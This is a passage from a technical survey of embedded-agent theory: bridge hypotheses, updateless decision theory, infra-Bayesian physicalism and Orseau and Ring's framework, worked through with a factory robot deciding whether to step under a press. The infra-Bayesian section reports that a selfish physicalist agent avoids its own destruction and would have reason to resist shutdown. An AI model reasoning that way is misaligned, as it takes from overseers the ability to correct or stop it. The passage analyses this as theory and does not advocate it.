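The post's author doubted that anyone could build these bridges, suspecting that there is no objective fact about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm and no way to test such a claim. A reader of *Building Phenomenological Bridges* had considered an extreme version of the problem, borrowed from Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006). Under a sufficiently complicated code, the atoms in a rock can stand for the steps of any computation, so a robot could believe that it was a rock. But the code would have to fit the robot's past experiences one by one, and it would almost certainly fail to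 predict the next few. The robot would then have to abandon the belief or keep lengthening the code.

Prediction can therefore refute many bad bridges, but it can't separate bridges that make the same predictions. The 2017 post also considers a practical test, which is to count a process as running a program to the extent that its results match the program's output. But different processes can have the same output. Merge sort and insertion sort, for example, put a list in the same order by quite different steps. Engineers could also remove a factory robot's processor and play back a recording of its usual commands. By this test alone, the robot would seem to be thinking for as long as the recording matched the commands the processor would have sent.

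### Physical and computational bridges

*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025), where SI stands for Solomonoff induction, reconstructs an argument from a talk by the writer cube_flipper. The post divides a model of the world into physics, a bridge that gives the experience at any place, and a pointer to the place where one is. It considers whether the shortest bridge links experiences to physical things or to computations. A physical bridge might match experiences to patterns in an electromagnetic field, while a computational bridge matches them to whatever hardware is running a certain program.

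The two bridges would give the robot different expectations about a backup. Suppose a computer in the office starts running the robot's program, with all its memories, as soon as the press destroys its machine. If the robot accepts a bridge to the circuits in its own machine, it expects the press to end its experiences, but if it accepts a computational bridge, it expects to carry on in the office and may not mind the press. It could not learn which bridge was right by watching ten other machines go through the same procedure, because both bridges predict that each backup would remember being a robot on the factory floor.

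According to cube_flipper, the Solomonoff prior favours the physical bridge because it is shorter. A computational bridge has to describe how electrical parts form logic gates, how the gates run machine code, and how that code runs programs in other languages. If each of five such layers takes 20 bits, the computational bridge is 100 bits longer.

A commenter replied that if a mind kept moving to new kinds of hardware, it would need a new physical bridge each time but the same computational one. If a physical bridge takes 30 bits for each kind of hardware and a computational bridge takes 130 bits in all, then after five kinds the physical bridges total 150 bits, and the computational bridge is about a million times as probable. The post's author was sympathetic, but pointed out that a defender of physical bridges would predict that the experiences change with the hardware, or that the mind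 is deluded in thinking they stay the same.

The author also rejected the claim that computational bridges must be long, based on an intuition that there is a simple theory of when a physical object implements a computation. The author concedes in the post that nobody has found such a theory, and that a simple definition might exist but be uncomputable, in which case no program of any length could contain it. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel propose a mathematical operation, the bridge transform, that roughly determines which computations a physical universe carries out.

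Separating the bridge from the pointer could help with itaibn0's objection that AIXI's programs have already singled out the robot's machine, so exempting it from the press might add few bits. A general bridge treats every place alike and doesn't contain the pointer. On a floor with 512 machines, a bridge that exempted only the robot would need 9 bits to identify its machine again. If Survivor is already 7 bits longer than Circuit, a version that applies only to this robot is 16 bits longer, and the odds against it are 65,536 to 1.

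The figure of 9 bits may be too high, because a conspicuous machine is easier to single out. *What does Solomonoff induction say about brain duplication* gives the example of two cameras, one with a gigantic iron arrow pointing at it. That camera may take fewer bits to specify and so get more probability. The 2025 post also concedes that a Solomonoff inductor might not keep the parts separate if merging them made a shorter program. A designer who wanted to stop the robot from exempting itself with only a few extra bits would have to enforce the separation.

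Even then, the separation penalises only a robot that makes an exception for itself. A bridge hypothesis on which every machine's experiences outlast its circuit, much as many people believe souls outlast bodies, needs no exception and avoids the extra 9 bits.

One commenter on *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* suggested that the correct bridge hypothesis might need no extra bits, because a complete description of a physical structure might determine what it is like to be that structure. If the physics implied Circuit in this way, only its rivals would need extra bits, and Survivor would need them to override what the physics implied. The commenter hoped to demonstrate this one day but did not claim to know it was true.

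## Proposals that do without bridge hypotheses

Bensinger proposed bridge hypotheses without much enthusiasm. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, he called them "extremely awkward", partly because they make the designer draw a permanent line between two kinds of belief. He also admitted that the line looks suspiciously dualistic. If the world is purely physical, an agent that understood itself completely should need only one description of the world, one that includes the agent.

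Bensinger concluded that an agent still has to keep its perceptions separate from its beliefs, because the perceptions are what change the beliefs. If Cai, his agent on the grid of tiles, had only perceptions, it would see colours without considering what they were evidence for. If it had only beliefs, its models of the world would never change. If it had both but no bridge between them, it would collect data and never use it. Bensinger argued that an agent can need both perceptions and beliefs even if the world contains only one kind of thing.

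A commenter observed that AIXI knows only about perceptions, and imagined an opposite agent that knows only about the world and represents each perception as a change in its model of the world. Bensinger knew of one theory, updateless decision theory, that might lead to something similar. He wrote that it removes the need for bridges "in a particularly bold way", by having no hypotheses that the agent updates, but he did not feel he understood it well enough to judge it.

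### Updateless decision theory

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. Most agents update their beliefs on what they have seen and then pick the best action. An updateless agent never changes the weights it gives to possible worlds, and it chooses a policy in advance, with an output for every input it might receive. It compares policies by working out what would happen in each possible world if its algorithm returned those outputs.

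In March 2014, in the discussion of one of Bensinger's posts, Dai argued that such an agent needs no special bridge. He reasoned that mathematical facts have physical consequences. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that a computer searching for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is greater than 2, will never find any. An algorithm's output for a given input is also a mathematical fact, so a decision has consequences wherever a physical system runs the algorithm that makes it.

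An agent may be unsure whether a computer is searching for counterexamples to Fermat's theorem, or whether a machine is running the agent's own decision algorithm. Dai thought these were two cases of one problem, and that any generally intelligent agent has to solve it, because otherwise the agent could not use mathematics to predict physical things.

Another participant described the agent's reasoning as a search for proofs of theorems of the form "if my algorithm follows this policy, that world has this value". Each theorem has to refer to the agent's own algorithm, which is possible by the same trick that lets a quine print its own code.

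A third participant explained why this agent should not drop the anvil. Before dropping it, the agent would search its models for everything that depends on its algorithm's output, and would find that much less of the world would depend on that output after the drop. Unless its preferences were very strange, it would rate that outcome poorly. It would also favour building a faster version of itself, because its later decisions would then affect more things.

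Losing influence is bad for an agent only if its goals require influence, as lmm had pointed out about AIXI and its linked machines. An updateless agent's goals are about worlds rather than the rewards it receives, so it can value what happens after it is gone. If it cared enough about the Earth, it could fly V_V's spaceship into the asteroid.

An updateless agent should also understand the machine that removes only a robot's processor. In a model of the factory, a robot without a processor doesn't move its arms, whatever its algorithm would have returned. So the agent, unlike AIXI, would not count on making good choices after the operation.

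### What an updateless robot learns from a wreck

An agent that never updates can still use evidence. Suppose there are two possible worlds, each with a weight of one half. In one, a press breaks any machine that goes under it, and in the other it does no harm. A robot first watches another machine go under the press. The robot can then stay at its bench, which is worth 6, or step under the press, which is worth 10 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't.

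| Policy | Deadly press | Harmless press | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay at the bench | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Always step under the press | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Step under it only if the other machine survived | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Step under it only if the other machine broke | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The third policy is best, so a robot that sees a wreck stays at its bench. Both worlds still have a weight of one half, but the wreck matters because the robot's output after seeing it has consequences only in the world where the press is deadly.

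If we add a world in which the press breaks every machine except the robot's, the robot sees a wreck both there and in the deadly world, so it must give the same output in both. As with AIXI's programs Stop and Continue, seeing more wrecks would not help it tell the two worlds apart. The robot stays at its bench if the deadly world has more than 40% of the two worlds' combined weight.

But the exception for the robot's machine can take more bits to specify here than it does for AIXI, whose programs have already singled out that machine. An updateless agent's worlds don't have to single out any machine, so the exception takes the full 12 bits, 9 to identify the machine and 3 to protect it. A prior that halves with each bit then makes the deadly world 4,096 times as probable as the world with the exception.

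Wrecks are more informative still if the crushed machines ran the robot's own algorithm, because they then rule out any world in which the press spares machines that run it. Any exception for the robot would have to depend on something else, such as its serial number or its having watched ten other machines break. So observing other machines is quite useful to an updateless robot, as long as it can recognise its own algorithm in them and has a sensible prior over worlds.

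### Yudkowsky's reply to Dai

Yudkowsky doubted both of those conditions. He thought updateless decision theory might answer one aspect of the problem, but it did not specify which worlds an agent should consider, how to weight them, or exactly how to identify the processes in a world that compute the same thing as the agent. He also asked how an agent could reason about large objects without simulating every atom, and how it should modify itself given that it is made of parts.

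Dai agreed that the prior was an unsolved problem. He thought much of the rest might follow from a good theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts an agent has not worked out. He considered a problem solved if it could be reduced to another that researchers must solve anyway.

Yudkowsky did not use "solved" that way. He expected a theory of logical uncertainty to resemble probability theory, which is sound but leaves a lot to fill in before anyone has a working model of the world. Bensinger added that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or teaches researchers something about the original one. He said concrete examples in which an updateless agent behaved better than AIXI would be very valuable.

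Yudkowsky and Dai also disagreed about sensors. The version of the theory that Yudkowsky knew chooses among maps from sequences of sensory input to actions. Dai saw no problem with this, because a preprocessor could digitize any data before passing it to the algorithm. Yudkowsky asked how the agent would change its map after getting a new sensor. That question would arise if engineers let the robot read a crushed twin's memory, as matheist proposed.

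One answer is to treat the upgraded agent as a successor that the old one builds. But then the old agent has to trust its successor, and Löb's theorem makes that hard when both rely on the same kind of proofs. Yudkowsky thought a bridge hypothesis might be more natural here, since it would let an AI treat any event in its memory as an observation.

Someone else asked what the agent's worlds should be made of, and what would happen if programmers described them in terms of quarks and physicists then discovered that quarks had parts. Dai had suggested counting every consistent mathematical structure as a possible world. That covers whatever physicists may find, but makes it hard to specify what the agent should want.

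### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism includes an explicit method for finding a computation in a world, which Yudkowsky had said was missing. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of probability distributions (a credal set) instead of a single one, and it judges each policy by the worst case in that set.

Each of the agent's hypotheses is a joint belief about physics and mathematics. The physical part describes the possible states of the world, such as the arrangement of a factory floor. The mathematical part lists what every program outputs, and the agent is unsure of many entries because it cannot run every program. The two parts depend on each other. For example, if a computer in the factory runs a program, the number on its screen depends on what the program outputs.

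To determine whether a world runs a program, the agent supposes that the program outputs one thing, then supposes that it outputs another, and compares the two resulting worlds. If they look the same, the agent has no reason to think that the world runs the program. If they have nothing in common, the world certainly runs it. For a program that outputs 0 or 1, Kosoy and Appel proved that

$$P(\text{not running})\;\le\;1-d(\varphi_0,\varphi_1)$$

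Here φ₀ and φ₁ are the probabilities of physical events given an output of 0 and of 1, and d is the largest difference between them for any event. If a lamp lights 90% of the time when the output is 0 and 30% of the time when it is 1, d is 0.6, so the probability that the program runs is at least 60%.

The agent, which has to know its own source code, then checks whether the world a hypothesis describes is running that code. Kosoy gave an example in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview by Daniel Filan. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It imagines its program receiving a red room as input and raising either its left hand or its right. If the world described by the hypothesis would differ between the two cases, that world is running the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see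 a red room.

The agent derives the link between circuits and experiences from the physics and its own source code, so it doesn't need a separate bridge hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel therefore add no bits to a hypothesis to account for a bridge.

The robot can apply the same test to its future. Suppose the press has crushed its machine, and the next input would be a black image. No arm moves and no memory cell changes whether the program would answer "left" or "right", so the crushed machine provides no evidence that the program is still running. Kosoy and Appel describe death as the point after which what the agent's program would do has no effect on the universe. The test gives the same result for a robot that has lost only its processor. A recording that happens to match the program's commands also fails the test, because it would stay the same if the program's output were different.

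The agent has to remain uncertain about its own future behaviour, because the method always counts a program as running if a hypothesis already fixes what the program outputs. Kosoy's example was that every universe counts as computing 2 + 2. A robot that was certain how its program would respond to a black image would therefore count that part of its program as running after the crash.

### What the wrecks contribute to a physicalist

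This robot learns a fact about physics from the wrecks, which is that the press leaves no working circuits. The rest of the inference follows from the set-up. The robot doesn't have to infer that it is one of the machines from its resemblance to them, because it can look for its own program on the factory floor. It also doesn't have to discover that its thinking depends on a machine, because the theory treats its thinking as a computation that some part of the world must run.

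The robot's resemblance to the ten machines can still help. Kosoy and Appel note that a Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it has no use for a theory of where it came from. A physicalist agent favours hypotheses that predict its existence. If one assembly line would explain both the ten machines and the robot, the robot's existence is evidence for that explanation.

Exceptions usually lengthen a hypothesis more than they do for AIXI. Kosoy and Appel imagine someone throwing a towel over a camera. A Cartesian agent might take seriously the idea that a constant of nature changes whenever all its pixels go black, because that event is simple to describe in terms of its input. The event is complicated to describe physically, because it involves one particular camera that has no special place in the laws of physics. A hypothesis in which the agent keeps seeing black forever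 would be longer by roughly the length of the agent's source code.

If the robot's program is a million bits long, this makes a disembodied afterlife extremely improbable. An indestructible machine is harder to rule out, because exempting one machine from the press might take only 12 bits to specify, as in the updateless robot's case. A world that runs every possible program might also take few bits to describe, and the robot's thinking would continue there. Kosoy and Appel expect worlds with very many copies of the agent to have little influence on its choices, because everything happens in those worlds whatever the agent does.

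Xia argued that AIXI could become a physicalist by itself. Kosoy and Appel object that a physicalist prior has to include the agent's source code, and AIXI has no finite source code. Kosoy later told Filan that another kind of Cartesian agent might discover physicalism if it had a computer on which it could run short versions of its own code.

The theory also treats memory differently from plain updateless reasoning. An updateless robot that remembers ten wrecks must consider worlds in which someone is running its program with false memories of them. Kosoy said that an agent that gave such worlds full weight could never learn anything with certainty. Her agent takes responsibility for a decision in a world only if that world has also run its program at every earlier step of the history it remembers. A night with the power off doesn't violate this condition, since the next input still follows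 the last one.

### Whether it can prefer not to exist

A physicalist agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't, because any description of the world might leave out finer detail that runs more programs. Kosoy told Filan that, for all the agent knows, something smaller than quantum fields encodes large numbers of suffering people. The robot therefore can't be certain that the press would end its thinking. But it judges policies by the worst case, and if it cares only about its own experiences, the worst case is that its thinking ends. So it avoids the press even though it isn't sure that it is mortal.

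The same uncertainty restricts what the agent can want. If it wanted a certain program not to run, the worst case would always be that the program was running anyway, and nothing the agent did could change that. So its preferences have to obey Kosoy and Appel's monotonicity principle, under which running more programs never makes an outcome worse. An agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room may prefer either colour, but it can't rank anything below seeing neither or above seeing both.

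A designer can't avoid the principle by specifying different preferences. Suppose the designer assigns a loss of 5 if a program that feels pain runs and a loss of 2 if it doesn't. The agent can never rule out the pain, so it counts a loss of 5 whether or not the program runs and has no reason to prevent the pain.

The agents with negative rewards in Martin and colleagues' proof walk under the press. Kosoy and Appel's selfish agent stays at the bench even when its rewards are negative, as the pessimistic agent with a credal set did, because it assumes the worst possible continuation of any life that is cut short. Designers therefore could not use negative rewards to make it destroy itself, and Kosoy and Appel point out that it would also have a reason to resist being shut down.

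An unselfish agent can accept its own death, since its worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. Even a selfish agent need not mind the press if the backup in the office takes over. Under the theory, it matters which computations run, but not how many times. Kosoy defended this by asking whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors contains one copy of a program or two, a question she saw no clear way to settle.

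People can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, so a reader asked how the theory could describe humans. Kosoy replied that she didn't know. She and Appel had suggested that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, that people should accept its odd consequences, or that people may obey the principle without realising it. Because "every death is the agent's first death", an agent with an open mind always gives some probability to an afterlife. Someone who would rather die than suffer might therefore doubt that death is the end. This does not easily explain people who are convinced that nothing follows death and would still choose it over great pain.

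In a review about a year after the original post, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange, but she still considered the theory her best guess about naturalized induction. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement, which it describes as the earlier version's biggest limitation. An agent could then prefer that a program not run, and its own end would no longer have to be the worst case.

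Other parts of the theory remain unfinished. Kosoy and Appel proved that, under certain conditions, their selfish agent values policies as a Cartesian agent would when a real boundary separates it from its environment. But their original post did not prove how quickly a physicalist agent learns or settle on a prior over its hypotheses. Several readers said the mathematics had kept them from assessing the theory at all.

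### Space-time embedded intelligence

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removed the boundary between agent and environment more simply than Kosoy and Appel's post did nine years later. It first moves the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then read and overwrite them, while a separate device still does the agent's computing. It then removes the device, so that the environment does this computing too. The result resembles a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses that tape like any other and can erase it.

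They define the best agent by

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_1\ldots\pi_{t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_1\ldots\pi_{t-1})\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_1\ldots\pi_t)+V(\pi_1\ldots\pi_t)\bigr]$$

Here π₁ is the agent's initial program, which cannot exceed a set length, and πₜ is what the agent's tape holds at step t. The designers' model of the world, ρ, gives the probability of each next state. The utility u scores the history of the tape, and γ sets the weight of each step.

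AIXI's formula has a "max" for every time step, but this one has only one, at the start, when the programmers choose the initial program. After that, the world determines everything, including what the agent does and whether it survives.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a particular pattern, called its "heart". Utility is 1 at every step while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. The agent may have to learn about gliders and avoid them, but the definition doesn't require it to have any idea of death.

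A robot's heart could be the circuit that runs its program. If the designers are sure that the press destroys such circuits, the best initial program may make the robot avoid the press by reflex, and watching ten machines break would not improve the program. If they are unsure, they choose among the same four policies as the updateless robot, and the best program makes the robot watch another machine first and step under the press only if that machine survives. Observing other machines is then useful, but the set-up already assumes that the robot is mortal.

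The designers, instead of the robot, now draw the inference from the wrecks. For them, the robot is the eleventh machine, so they can predict its fate from the other ten without recognising themselves in any of them. But they have to supply ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that they greatly lack insight into it, since it stands for the universe we live in.

They also point out that once the world contains the agent's code, no agent can match every other agent in every environment. For any program, there is a world that gives it a reward of 0 at every step and gives all other programs 1. On the factory floor, this could be a press that crushes only machines running one particular program. A robot running that program could watch any number of machines with other programs come out unharmed, and still be crushed if it followed them.

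Orseau and Ring write that their framework makes it possible to discuss what it means for an agent to live and die, but they don't settle the question. The boundary between the agent and the rest of the world may blur soon after the first step, and the heart may drift away from the cells where it began. In practice, the designers' utility function determines when the agent has died.

The definition also avoids a difficulty about self-reference. An agent that calculates the consequences of its actions affects the world by calculating, so it has to take its own calculation into account. Instead of specifying how, Orseau and Ring score every possible initial program and select the best, which will handle self-reference as well as its world requires. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) returns to the difficulty for self-improving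 agents of this kind.

Kosoy told Filan that Orseau and Ring's approach had problems and never really took off. Wyeth and Hutter think it seems to capture every problem that comes from being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. If ρ were accurate, the formula would rank a program that learned from the wrecks higher than one that walked under the press, but it gives no guidance on how to write such a program.
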